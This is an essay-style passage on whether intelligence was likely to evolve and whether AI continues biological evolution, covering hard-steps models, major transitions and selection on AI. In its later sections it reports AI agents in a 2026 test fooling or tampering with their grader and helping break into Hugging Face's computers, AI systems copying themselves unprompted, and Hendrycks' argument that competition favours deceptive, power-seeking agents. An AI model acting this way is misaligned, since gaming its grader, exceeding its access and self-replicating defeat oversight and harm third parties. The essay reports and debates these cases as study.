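Our existence doesn't rule out the possibility that intelligence takes a very long time to evolve on average. This is because of an *observer selection effect*, a bias that arises because only a world where intelligence evolved contains anyone to ask how likely that was. Imagine two universes, each with a billion planets like the young Earth, where intelligence evolves on half the planets in the first universe and on only one in the second. Intelligent inhabitants of either universe who look back will find an unbroken series of successes leading to intelligence. The fact that it evolved here is therefore weak evidence that it was likely, unless we have some other reason to think we are in the universe with more observers.

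In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter looked for evidence in the timing of human evolution. The Earth was nearly 5 billion years old when humans appeared, and the Sun will burn hydrogen for about 10 billion years. Carter saw no reason why evolution should take about as long to produce intelligence as a star lasts, since the two depend on different processes. If evolution usually needs much less time, he argued, we should have appeared when the Earth was much younger. If it usually needs far more, most planets never produce observers, and the rare exceptions tend to produce them late. Carter thought this last possibility fitted best.

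He then supposed that the path to intelligence includes one or more *hard steps*. A step is hard if the outcome requires it and it would usually take much longer than the time available. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, gives the example of throwing two sixes in a row. This is easy with hundreds of throws, but he would call it hard with only a dozen, when the chance is about 24 percent.

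If a step takes 100 billion years on average and a planet is habitable for 5.5 billion, the chance that the step happens in any particular million years is tiny, and almost the same at the end of the habitable period as at the beginning. So if the step does happen in time, it is about equally likely to have happened at any point in that period. A step that takes 100 trillion years on average would happen in time about a thousand times less often, but its timing would be spread just as evenly.

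Suppose *n* hard steps must happen in order within a window of length *T*. In the rare cases where they all do, their dates look like *n* points chosen at random from that window. These dates divide the window into *n* + 1 intervals, including the wait before the first step and the time left after the last. Each interval averages *T*/(*n* + 1).

The economist Robin Hanson illustrated this with a burglar who has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The table shows the average time to open each lock, both without a time limit and in the rare cases when the burglar opens all five within the hour.

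| Lock | Average time with no limit | Average time when all five open within the hour |
|---|---|---|
| First | 36 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Second | 6 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| Third | 1 hour | 12 minutes |
| Fourth | 10 hours | 14 minutes |
| Fifth | 100 hours | 14 minutes |
| Time left over | | 14 minutes |

The fifth lock is ten times harder than the fourth, but nobody could tell this from the time spent on each lock in the successful burglaries. Likewise, the dates of hard steps in the Earth's past would not show how hard each step was.

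The time left for complex life on Earth can be used to estimate the number of hard steps, *n*. Carter first assumed that life had about 5 billion years left out of 10, which suggested one or two hard steps. Later research indicated that the brightening Sun will make the planet too hot for complex life in about 1 billion years. If the window is 5.5 billion years, then 5.5/(*n* + 1) = 1, so *n* is 4.5, or about four or five steps. Carter revised his estimate to four to eight.

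This estimate is very rough, because the time left would vary widely among successful planets. With only one hard step, about 18 percent of these planets would have a billion years or less left. With 12, about 9 percent would have a billion years or more left, so one observation can't rule out either number of steps.

If the estimate is about right, the roughly 600 million years since the first animals probably included only one or two hard steps. That doesn't mean intelligence was likely once animals existed, because a single step can be as hard as the fifth lock, or far harder.

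### How unlikely could the steps have been?

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, reversed Carter's question. They chose the steps in advance and used their dates to estimate how long each would take on average. Their longest list included the origins of life, cells with nuclei, sexual reproduction and human intelligence.

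They used Bayesian statistics, which start with a range of possibilities and reweight each by how well it fits the evidence. For each step, they allowed average times from about five minutes, the fastest doubling time of bacteria, to 10 billion billion years, with equal weight on each tenfold range. To account for the selection effect, they considered only planets where every step succeeded and tested how well each combination of average times predicted the actual dates.

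The table gives the final weight they placed on average times short enough for intelligence to have had more than a 1 percent chance of evolving while the Earth is habitable.

| Steps in the model | Weight before using the dates | Weight after using the dates |
|---|---|---|
| Life and intelligence | 42% | 2.6% |
| Life, cells with nuclei and intelligence | 27% | 0.22% |
| Life, cells with nuclei, sex and intelligence | 18% | 0.03% |

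The dates count against very quick steps, because a step that usually takes a million years would hardly ever take a billion. They don't count against very slow steps because, as with the burglar's locks, the time a hard step took doesn't show how hard it was. The dates therefore shift probability toward long average times, but how far depends on the longest average time the researchers allow, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge. In the three-step model, they would have had to rule out averages above about 40 billion years to reach even a 10 percent probability that intelligence had a better than 1 in 10 chance of evolving. They consider such a limit unreasonable when so little is known about how the steps happened. A biologist who thinks that each step follows fairly reliably under the right conditions might accept it, so the result supports the claim that intelligence could be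 extremely rare more strongly than the claim that it is extremely rare.

Finding that a step had happened twice would change the result much more than finding that it had happened earlier than previously thought. Even with fossils of cells with nuclei from 3 billion years ago, the average wait for such cells to evolve could still be more than a trillion years. But a second, unrelated origin of life would show that life's origin was not astronomically unlikely.

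A different view of observer selection would also overturn the result. Under the *self-indication assumption*, we should consider a possible universe more probable in proportion to how many observers it contains. Our existence would then be stronger evidence for a universe where intelligence evolves on half a billion planets than for one where it evolves on a single planet. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that this assumption would also favour almost any theory, however bizarre, that posits enough observers. They leave open whether the assumption is right, and philosophers still disagree about it.

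### Were there any hard steps?

Carter assumes that nothing else delayed our arrival. In a 2025 paper, Mills and colleagues say they think the Earth's environment did. By their estimate, people need at least 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and the atmosphere didn't reliably reach that level until about 400 million years ago. Fire needs even more. Humans therefore could not have lived here for the first 91 percent of the Earth's history, however easy they were to evolve. Animals and cells with nuclei also couldn't evolve until oxygen rose, though they needed much less of it.

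This changes the calculation considerably. If the window for human-like life opened 400 million years ago and will close in a billion years, it is 1.4 billion years long. Humans appeared with about a billion years left, which suggests that there were no hard steps within the window, or perhaps one.

Mills and colleagues also question whether the candidate steps, some of which biologists count as major transitions, were as exceptional as they seem. A step may seem to have happened only once because the other lineages that took it died out without leaving fossils. For instance, plants and algae descend from a cell that took in a photosynthetic bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, but an amoeba called *Paulinella* did something similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they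 had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would not know about them. The first lineage to take a step may also prevent others from following, by occupying the available niches or changing the environment. For example, oxygen from photosynthesis destroyed the conditions in which life had begun.

These are possible explanations, and Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. Carter had already considered the oxygen objection in 2007. Living things produced the oxygen, so its rise may have depended on a hard step. Mills and colleagues reply that once photosynthesis had evolved, the rise may have been only a matter of time, but they can't show that photosynthesis was easy to evolve.

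In *Life Without Hard Steps?* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson grants that any one step might have been delayed until the environment was right. But he thinks it would then be a remarkable coincidence that the steps are fairly evenly spaced, and that the typical gap is about as long as Earth will remain habitable. Mills and colleagues put the average gap between five popular candidates for hard steps at 0.84 billion years, close to the billion or so years of habitability left.

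The even spacing is weaker evidence than Hanson suggests. Under the model, the gaps are equal on average but should vary a lot on any one planet. The shortest gap between the five candidates is about half a billion years. If five points fall at random on a line representing 5.5 billion years, all four gaps between them are at least that long only about 10 percent of the time. The five steps are therefore more regular than expected under the model, perhaps because researchers chose them from a much longer list of important events. The match with the time left is harder to dismiss, but it is a single coincidence.

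Hanson also asks why, if intelligence evolves easily, we see no sign of civilizations spreading through space. Mills and colleagues note that searches have covered very little of the sky. Civilizations might also be common but unable or unwilling to spread.

Telescopes may eventually provide better evidence. If many Earth-like planets turn out to have oxygen-rich atmospheres produced by life, the origin of life and of photosynthesis were probably not hard steps. We would learn much less about the last step, from clever animals to a species that builds telescopes, because a planet whose most intelligent animals were like crows and octopuses would have the same kind of atmosphere.

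## Are the major transitions steps toward intelligence?

Some candidates for hard steps, such as the origin of cells with nuclei, are also on biologists' list of the major transitions in evolution. The list begins with molecules that copy themselves and ends with human language, so it is easy to read as a progression with AI as the next step. Sutton used the same phrase when he told Patel that the change from replicators to designed entities was "a major transition".

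John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry published the list in their 1995 book *The Major Transitions in Evolution* to explain how some lineages had become so much more complex than the first living things. They looked for two kinds of change. In the first, units that used to reproduce on their own become able to reproduce only as parts of something larger. In the second, a new way of storing and passing on information appears. Szathmáry cut the list from eight transitions to seven in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0* (2015).

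| 1995 list | 2015 list |
|---|---|
| Self-copying molecules gather in compartments | Protocells, the simplest cells, including the origin of chromosomes |
| Separate genes join into chromosomes | Now part of the origin of protocells |
| DNA and proteins take over jobs that RNA had done alone | The genetic code and bacteria-like cells |
| Cells with nuclei | Cells with nuclei, including the origin of sex |
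| Sexual reproduction | Now part of the origin of cells with nuclei |
| Not listed | Plastids, the parts of plant and algal cells that carry out photosynthesis |
| Animals, plants and fungi evolve from single cells | Multicellularity |
| Colonies in which some members do not reproduce | Eusocial animal societies, such as those of ants and termites |
| Human societies with language | Human societies with language |

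Szathmáry dropped sex as a separate transition partly because a mating pair, unlike a cell, does not produce more units like itself. He added plastids because their bacterial ancestor entered a kind of cell that was already well established.

### From single cells to a body

Multicellularity is a good example of how these transitions work because, by Szathmáry's count, it has evolved more than 20 times. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) divides the process into two steps. Cells first form a cooperative group, which then becomes an individual.

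Cells can form a group by gathering or by staying attached after they divide. A clump may be too big for a predator to swallow, and its cells can make better use of the substances they release. Specialized cells come later, so their advantages can't explain why the first groups formed.

A group of cells is vulnerable to members that take the benefits without contributing. Whether selection favours helping depends on how closely the cells are related. Hamilton's rule says that a gene for helping spreads if *rB* is greater than *C*, where *C* is what the helper loses, *B* is what the recipient gains and *r* is their relatedness. Suppose a cell gives up two descendants so that its neighbours can leave three more. In a clone, *r* is 1, and 1 × 3 is more than 2, so selection favours the sacrifice. If *r* is 0.5, the cell gains only 1.5, which is less than the 2 it gives up, so it does better by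 reproducing. A larger benefit could make helping worthwhile even then, but West and colleagues point out that the cells would still have conflicting interests. These conflicts disappear only in a clone, where each cell does best by doing whatever is best for the group.

Permanent multicellularity has evolved only in lineages whose cells stay together after dividing. In *Dictyostelium* slime moulds, by contrast, separate cells gather when conditions are harsh. These moulds can live as single cells for many generations, and cells that cheat are a persistent problem.

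Once conflict is low, cells can specialize, but specializing helps only if concentrating on one task brings increasing returns. Suppose two cells each have one unit of effort to divide between swimming and reproducing, and the return on each task is the square of the effort. If both cells split their effort evenly, they achieve 2 × 0.5² = 0.5 units of each task. If one only swims and the other only reproduces, they achieve 1 unit of each. With diminishing returns, such as the square root of effort, two cells that split their effort would do better, with 1.41 units of each. Some green algae related to *Volvox* have small cells that beat their flagella to keep the colony afloat, and large ones that reproduce.

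Reproduction as a unit is harder to explain. Selection among groups can't have created it, because such selection acts only on groups that already reproduce. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, suggests that the surroundings may at first cause groups to reproduce. He imagines a pond in which cells need oxygen from the surface and can stay there only by clinging to reeds. One cell settles on each reed, and its descendants form a mat that eventually grows too heavy and sinks. A cell from another mat then drifts to the empty reed and starts a new mat. The mats now have offspring that resemble them, although the cells have not evolved any ability to produce such offspring. Selection among mats can then favour cells that grow slowly and make more glue, and later a life cycle that alternates between cells that hold the mat together and cells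 that disperse. Experimenters have seen such life cycles evolve in bacteria.

Eventually the cells can no longer reproduce without the body. Some conflict remains, and the most familiar example is cancer, in which cells multiply in a way that harms the body.

None of these stages requires a brain or favors intelligence. They made brains possible, because a nervous system coordinates many cells. But plants, fungi and seaweeds became multicellular without evolving a nervous system.

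### Is the list a ladder?

In their 2011 chapter *The Miscellaneous Transitions in Evolution*, McShea and Carl Simpson objected that the list mixes different kinds of event. The origin of cells with nuclei combined separate organisms into one. The genetic code changed how cells use information. Language was a third kind of event, and Mills and colleagues note that it did not merge people into a larger individual. West and colleagues leave out the genetic code, sex and language for similar reasons. They also judge that human societies fail both of their tests for a new individual, because the members don't depend on the group to reproduce and still have serious conflicts of interest.

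Szathmáry defends including different kinds of events among the major transitions, saying he would be surprised if all of evolution's greatest achievements fitted a single description. He quotes the biologist David Queller's remark that the theory resembles two books, "The Acquisition of Inheritance Characteristics" and "Cooperators since Life Began". That is a fair defence of a list of important events, but it doesn't make them steps toward intelligence, because they are not all advances on the same scale.

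Some researchers think that human groups have begun to turn into larger individuals. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes a proposal that tribes with distinct cultures were early forms of such individuals more than half a million years ago. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* argues instead that cultural evolution may include major transitions, but not the formation of new individuals.

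The list also doesn't describe a single path. An oak, a honeybee and a human have each inherited five of the seven transitions on the 2015 list. All three share the transitions to cells, the genetic code, nuclei and multicellularity. The fifth is plastids for the oak, eusocial colonies for the honeybee and language for the human. (Szathmáry sees a form of eusociality in human grandmothers' help with raising children, but counts it as a stage in the origin of language.) Bacteria have inherited two and are still widespread. *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* explains that "transition" does not mean that complex organisms replace simpler ones, since both continue to exist.

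Few of the major transitions concern cognition. The first four happened before animals existed. Eusocial colonies depend on signals and sometimes on learning, but language is the only transition that is mainly about thought and communication.

### Does life tend to add levels?

One part of the list does look like a trend. The most deeply nested organisms have gone from simple cells to cells with nuclei, then to bodies made of such cells, and then to colonies made of bodies. McShea's distinction applies here too, since this rise in the maximum could have been driven or passive. Szathmáry himself suggests first testing the hypothesis that it came from random movement away from a minimum.

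There have been too few major transitions for a statistical test, so Marcot and McShea (2015), in *Increasing hierarchical complexity throughout the history of life*, studied smaller changes in how far a group functions as an individual. For example, a colony becomes more of an individual if its members specialize and come to depend on each other, and less of one if they return to living alone. Marcot and McShea used published evolutionary trees for a wide range of organisms to work out where such changes had probably happened, then tested whether increases and decreases had occurred at equal rates. Most analyses detected no difference, but in several taxonomic groups decreases were more likely.

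A test like this can easily miss a modest bias. If a group had undergone ten independent changes, at least nine would have to be increases to show an upward bias convincingly by the usual standard. Even if each change had a 70 percent chance of being an increase, that would happen only about 15 percent of the time. But an upward tendency would seldom make decreases look more likely than increases, so the groups where decreases did look more likely are hard to reconcile with a general drive toward more levels. The small changes may also follow different rules from the large ones.

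Levels could still build up because they are hard to lose. Once a mitochondrion has transferred most of its genes to the nucleus, for instance, it can't easily return to living alone. If additions are rare but losses are rarer, the number of levels will tend to rise. This asymmetry has exceptions. West and colleagues note that some parasites have lost their mitochondria and several lineages have lost their plastids. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes cancers that spread between dogs, between Tasmanian devils and between shellfish. Each began as cells in one animal's body and became a lineage of parasitic cells that has outlived that animal.

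### The case for an ordered sequence

In 2000, the palaeontologists Andrew Knoll and Richard Bambach proposed a version of the ladder that avoids some of these problems. They divided the history of life into six "megatrajectories": the origin of life up to the last common ancestor of all living things, the diversification of bacteria and similar cells, single cells with nuclei, multicellular organisms, life on land, and intelligence with technology. Each gave life new ways to use its surroundings and depended on those before it. They suggested that life might repeatedly reach an upper limit and then get past it, rather than wander aimlessly away from a lower limit as Gould proposed.

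This would explain why complexity can stall for a long time and then rise again. It also fits the survival of simple organisms, because only one lineage has to become more complex. The order of events is also constrained, since animals could not exist before cells.

Each stage needs the one before it but does not necessarily lead to the next. Nobody can build the third floor of a house before the second, yet most houses with two floors never get a third. Knoll and Bambach's sequence gives good reason to think that intelligent animals would appear late if they appeared at all, but much less reason to think that they had to appear.

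Milan Ćirković and Robert Bradbury later added a seventh megatrajectory, evolution beyond biology, which would begin with AI at least as capable as humans. This is a reasonable candidate by Knoll and Bambach's standard, because machines that could operate and multiply in empty space would use environments that no organism can. But the standard measures how much a change expands the range of usable environments, so a seventh change could meet it even if the first six were not leading toward it.

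### Transitions in the organization of brains

A list built around cognition might suit successionists better. In *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, Barron, Halina and Klein (2023) propose five transitions in how nervous systems process information. They define each transition by how signals flow through the system, because they think lists based on impressive abilities tend to favour whatever makes humans special.

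| Organization | Example | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralized: a net of nerve cells with no brain | Hydras, small relatives of jellyfish | Getting used to harmless stimuli, and some simple associations |
| Centralized: a brain combines signals from the senses and directs the body | Flatworms | Learning that combines several senses or depends on context |
| Recurrent: outputs loop back and affect earlier stages | Insects | Linking events separated in time, and selective attention |
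| Laminated: several looping systems work in parallel and interact | Vertebrates, octopuses and their relatives | Predicting the results of actions over different timescales |
| Reflective: the brain can represent and change its own flow of control | Humans | Symbolic language, and learning better ways to approach a task |

Barron and colleagues suggest that each change spread because it did an existing job more efficiently, not because of the abilities it later made possible. For example, a recurrent network can run signals through the same cells several times, whereas a one-way network needs extra layers of cells to do the same work. Once recurrent networks existed, signals could keep circulating after the stimulus had gone, which provided a new kind of working memory. Barron and colleagues describe this as a possible account, since there is little direct evidence of how the changes happened.

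Barron and colleagues call the sequence of major transitions "cumulative but not progressive". Later kinds of organization build on earlier ones, which makes the sequence the closest thing in biology to a ladder of intelligence, but simpler kinds can have advantages. A nematode worm can survive damage that would cripple a more complex animal, and recurrent networks need more training than simpler ones. A small animal with a short life may have little use for great flexibility.

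The scheme gives mixed support to the claim that intelligence had to evolve. Laminated organization probably evolved at least twice, in vertebrates and in octopuses and their relatives, but reflective organization appears only in humans. These transitions also differ in kind from most of those on the 1995 list, because the animal remains the unit that reproduces however its brain changes.

### Could humans and AI become one individual?

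The change Sutton describes does not fit the biologists' idea of a new individual, because nothing that used to reproduce on its own becomes part of a larger whole. He even told Patel that future AIs "may not be replicated at all", because existing AIs might simply design new ones. The change fits the other half of the 1995 definition better. If language counts as a transition because it gave people a new way to pass on information, minds that can make exact copies of what they have learned might count too. But such a transition need not involve succession, since language did not replace genes and people still inherit both.

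In a 2023 paper, Rainey considers a transition that would meet the stricter definition. He thinks people are very unlikely to merge into anything like a honeybee colony, because members of human groups differ genetically and can gain by breaking rules that require sacrifice. A partnership between one person and one AI would be easier to arrange. A law could require every child to receive an AI device loaded with a copy of what is on the parents' devices. Each pair of person and AI would then have offspring pairs that resembled it, and some pairs would leave more offspring than others. Natural selection could therefore act on the pairs even if human DNA did not encode the AI.

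Rainey describes an experiment that shows how selection can hold two partners together. It used two strains of bacteria that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. Researchers put equal mixtures into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they discarded half the communities and used each of the others to start two new ones. When they chose at random which to keep, the faster-growing green strain had taken over completely after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities closest to an even mixture, both strains survived.

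The researchers had to keep choosing, though, and 35 human generations would take roughly 900 years. AI systems would change beyond recognition many times in that time. Inheritance is a more immediate problem. Hundreds of millions of people use the same few models, which companies update centrally, so a child's AI today is probably about as similar to a neighbour's as to a parent's. West and colleagues suggest that partners of different species merge only under restrictive conditions, such as when hosts pass their partners directly to their own offspring. Rainey's law would create that condition, but it does not exist.

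In 2023 Rainey called such transitions "imminently realizable". His 2026 paper is more cautious and separates three possibilities. In the first, AI systems like today's large language models persist and change how selection acts on people, but do not reproduce. In the second, AI systems that do reproduce could form partnerships with humans, as separate species sometimes do. In the third, parents could pass AI on to their children, as he proposed earlier. Only the last two could produce a new individual. He adds that AI might allow companies to reproduce, if software could store a firm's routines, set up similar firms elsewhere and recruit people who would follow its decisions. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that the paper sets out how to recognize such a transition and does not predict one.

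Even if a new individual formed, it might not be more intelligent than its parts. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, argues that a unit of selection need not be a unit of thought. Shi describes five levels of integration between people and AI, from using a tool to sharing one continuing set of memories and ideas that both can revise and use for many purposes. People already rely on AI to find and organize information, but nobody has shown that the highest level exists. Conversely, a person and an AI could think together closely without reproducing as a pair.

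### Incorporation and replacement

In the classic transitions to a new individual, the parts usually lost their independence but survived inside the whole. Genes still exist in chromosomes, and the mitochondria in most human cells descend from a once free-living bacterium. Human mitochondria have only 37 genes of their own, whereas their ancestor probably had more than a thousand. In 2002 McShea reported that cells in animals and land plants tend to have fewer kinds of internal parts than free-living single cells do.

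If AI simply displaced humanity, people would not become parts of a larger individual. Rainey similarly describes the expansion of some human societies and their replacement of others as a largely ecological process, like grey squirrels replacing red squirrels in parts of Britain. The grey squirrels did not form a larger individual with the red ones, and they did not need greater intelligence to replace them.

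The comparison with major transitions better fits the idea of merging with machines, but it should not reassure people who want to do so. When two microbes combined to form the first cells with nuclei, one gave rise to the nucleus, while the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy largely under the nucleus's control. Rainey warns that humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position even though they created AI, because selection would act on the combined individual regardless of which partner had produced the other.

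## Is AI development a continuation of biological evolution?

Selection could act on AI systems even without such a partnership, by making some models more common than others. The novelist Samuel Butler applied Darwin's theory to machines in 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, and predicted that they would one day "hold the real supremacy over the world". The philosophers Boudry and Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine?* that many such early predictions assumed that natural selection drives life toward perfection, which made machines the obvious next step. Without that assumption, anyone who says that AI continues evolution has to show that the process now producing AI is the same one that produced animal brains.

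### Do AI models meet the conditions for natural selection?

In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin listed three conditions for natural selection: variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, points out that none of them requires genes, and argues that AI meets all three. Models vary in their goals, knowledge and abilities. Developers make new models by adjusting old ones or training on their output, and even a model trained from scratch reuses earlier designs and data. Companies and users run some models in huge numbers and abandon others.

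Web browsers also meet Lewontin's conditions, as Hendrycks says. Chrome spread because people liked its features, while Internet Explorer became slow and insecure and lost its users. Browsers are not the next stage of evolution, so meeting the conditions is not enough to show that AI is.

A more useful question is how much of the change in AI comes from selection. The *Price equation*, which Hendrycks also cites, divides the change in a trait's average across a population into two parts: the change that arises because some parents leave more offspring than others, and the change that arises because offspring differ from their parents. Suppose two AI models are equally common and score 40 and 60 on some test, so the average is 50. Users then run three copies of the better model's successor for every copy of the weaker model's successor. If each successor were identical to its predecessor,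 the average would rise to 55. If developers also make each successor 20 points better, the average rises to 75, with 5 points of the increase coming from selection and 20 from redesign.

In wild animals, redesign usually adds almost nothing to a useful trait or slightly worsens it, because mutations arise without regard to what would help. In AI, redesign probably accounts for the larger part of the change, although nobody seems to have measured it.

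### Where variants come from and who chooses between them

| | Wild animals | Domestic animals | AI models today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of new variants | Mutation and the reshuffling of genes | Mainly mutation and the reshuffling of genes | Design and training by researchers, increasingly with help from AI |
| What decides which variants multiply | Survival and reproduction in their surroundings | Mainly breeders | Developers, customers and regulators |
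| Where traits come from | Almost entirely parents | Almost entirely parents | Earlier models, rival models and published research |
| Foresight | None | In choosing which animals breed | In making variants and in choosing between them |

Boudry and Friederich, following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, treat being Darwinian as a matter of degree and place AI far from the typical case. Cells make occasional errors when copying their DNA, which creates variation for selection to act on. Computers usually copy models without error, so almost all variation has to come from training and design. Developers can also take ideas from competitors or start again from scratch, whereas a bat cannot acquire a gene for better eyesight from an owl.

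AI systems now produce some of the variants. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 project, AI agents rewrite their own code, test the new versions on programming problems and keep the ones that do well. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, objects that people chose those problems and so decided which agents would have descendants. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models a similar process, in which programs design their successors but people control which programs prosper.

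In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, the finance researchers Lo and Zhao (2026) used a mathematical model to compare such self-directed change with natural selection. Each individual in the model chooses one of two actions, and only those who choose the action that works in that generation leave offspring. If action A works in 80 percent of generations, the lineage that grows fastest in the long run is one in which 80 percent of members choose A, because a lineage that always chose A would die out the first time it failed. By their formula, a lineage that splits evenly grows about 18 percent less per generation. If the 80 percent lineage starts out a million times rarer than the evenly split one, natural selection takes about 72 generations, on average, to make the two equally common.

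Individuals that can learn, and pass on what they have learned, can adapt without waiting for a rare lineage to spread. Agents that also generate several versions of themselves and keep the best adapt even faster, if they learn well enough. This supports Moravec's and Sutton's expectation that designed minds will improve much faster than animals did. But the extra speed comes from learning and foresight, which natural selection lacks, so the history of natural selection is a poor guide to how fast designed minds will improve. Foresight can also be wrong, and when agents in the model judge their new versions by a mistaken goal, trying more versions leads them to the wrong behaviour sooner.

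### Would selection make AI selfish?

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks selection will shape AI and that the result could be catastrophic. He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. His example is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat the ant and become the fluke's next host.

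Suppose one company tells its AI agents never to break the law, and another tells its agents only not to get caught breaking it. The second company's agents have more options, so they will sometimes earn more, and other companies will copy that company. Competition also gives companies a reason to drop human checks that slow the agents down. Hendrycks expects agents that deceive people and seek power to spread in this way, even if some developers build agents that do neither.

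Boudry and Friederich reply that Hendrycks changes the meaning of natural selection partway through his argument. Lewontin's conditions hold whether or not a breeder decides which animals reproduce, but the tendency toward selfishness comes from blind selection, in which nobody decides. Breeders have made many kinds of dog gentle and obedient, partly because owners often kill dogs that attack people or stop them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich count a population as domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard today's AI is domesticated, since GPT-5 did not emerge from GPT-4 through competition with other models in the wild.

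They also doubt that market competition necessarily makes AI more dangerous. Flying became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers wanted safety and regulators required it. But domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since people have bred dogs to fight, and armies may want AI that is good at killing.

Szathmáry, who helped draw up the list of major transitions, takes the other side. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without them. Their main objection to the comparison with farm animals, which Boudry quotes, is that farmers select for traits such as milk or fur, but developers select for cognitive ability, "closing the very gap that enables human control". Boudry answers that chess programs have improved for decades without becoming harder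 to control.

But a chess program can only choose moves, while today's AI agents write software and act on the internet. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, cite a 2026 test at OpenAI involving about 1,200 agents. Much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 helped break into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents had not evolved in the wild, so Boudry can still argue that blind selection is not shaping AI. But the case shows that AI can escape its developers' control even while they control its reproduction.

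Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add in *Reply to Boudry* that people can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or broke into other computers to do so. Copying meets only one of Lewontin's three conditions, inheritance. Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also judged animals by their behaviour and appearance, without knowing about genetics. But he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

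Everyone in this dispute therefore wants to keep AI from reproducing in the wild, but AI would most clearly continue evolution by natural selection if it did reproduce there. It would not necessarily become more intelligent. Around 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray released an 80-instruction program that copied itself into Tierra, a virtual world where programs competed for memory and processing time. Parasites of about 45 instructions soon evolved. Like tapeworms, which have lost their guts, they had lost the instructions for copying themselves and used their neighbours' instead.

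### A model of humans and AI evolving together

In their second paper, Lo and Zhao ask what would happen if selection acted on humans and AI while each affected the other's growth. All the running copies in an AI lineage share software and equipment, so they can all fail at once. After a failure, copies survive only if people restore them or the lineage can repair itself. Some copies are *aligned*, which here means they spend part of their resources serving people. Others are *self-directed* and spend everything on making more copies. People try to restore the copies that helped them, but sometimes restore the wrong ones.

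Helping people works like insurance for an AI lineage, which gives up some growth in normal times for a better chance of recovery after a failure. If people always restore the right copies and offer no other rewards, and the lineage cannot repair itself, selection favours a lineage in which a share *p*/*c* of the copies are aligned, up to 100 percent. Here *p* is the chance of a failure in each AI generation and *c* is the fraction of its resources that an aligned copy gives up. With a 2 percent chance of failure and a 10 percent sacrifice, the share is 20 percent.

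Even that modest share can disappear. With the same numbers, selection favours no aligned behaviour once a lineage's capacity for self-repair reaches about a fifth of what people provide. It also favours none if people target their help with less than about 86 percent accuracy, even when the lineage cannot repair itself.

What happens to humanity depends mainly on whether AI can do without people.

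| Situation in the model | Humans | AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI cannot repair itself, and people can restore less as their numbers fall | Do not die out | Risks dying out if human help stops |
| AI can outgrow humans without their help, and enough of it is aligned | Keep growing | Keeps growing |
| AI can outgrow humans without their help, and too little of it is aligned | Die out | Comes to outnumber humans by an ever larger factor |
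| AI can outgrow humans without their help, and more people can provide more help | Grow or die out, depending partly on when failures happen | Keeps growing |

Lo and Zhao simulated the last situation 1,000 times from the same starting point, changing only the sequence of failures. In 52 percent of the runs, the aligned share became large enough within ten human generations to secure humanity's survival.

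Punishing self-directed AI can help, but harsher penalties are not always better. In one example, a 10 percent cut in the reproduction of copies judged self-directed is too small to change what selection favours. A 30 percent cut favours aligned copies, but a 90 percent cut favours copies that only appear aligned, because people also punish some honest copies by mistake.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions. Lo and Zhao assume that self-directed AI harms people, and that the harm grows as the ratio of AI to people rises. They mostly let AI behaviour adjust immediately to whatever selection favours, though in reality this could take many generations. They describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. Even so, the model shows that selection on AI need not lead to any one outcome. It also contains no measure of intelligence, so superior intelligence is not the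 reason humans die out in some cases.

### Kurzweil's curve

Ray Kurzweil argues that biology and technology form a single accelerating process. His best-known evidence is a graph in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which covers milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. It plots how long ago each milestone happened against the time until the next one, using logarithmic scales on both axes. The points fall close to a straight line, and the intervals shrink from hundreds of millions of years to a few decades.

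A process that runs at a constant rate could produce the same line. Suppose one important event has happened every year for a billion years, and someone making a list today remembers an event from *t* years ago with probability 1/*t*. On average, the list will contain a little over two events from between 10 and 100 years ago, and a little over two from between 100 million and a billion years ago. The recent events on the list will be decades apart, and the ancient ones hundreds of millions of years apart.

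On such a list, the typical interval after an event is a fixed fraction *k* of the event's age. Taking logarithms gives log(interval) = log(age) + log(*k*), which is a straight line. A process that accelerated could give the same line, so the graph can't show whether acceleration occurred.

Such lists are likely to have fewer entries for the distant past, because its records are poorer and people divide recent history more finely, counting the telephone, the computer and the personal computer separately. The biological milestones also follow the branch that led to humans. A similar list for the house mouse might include the first vertebrates, the first mammals, the first rodents and the genus *Mus*, which arose roughly 500, 200, 60 and 7 million years ago. The intervals shrink from about 300 to 140 to 53 million years, so evolution would also appear to accelerate along the branch that led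 to mice.

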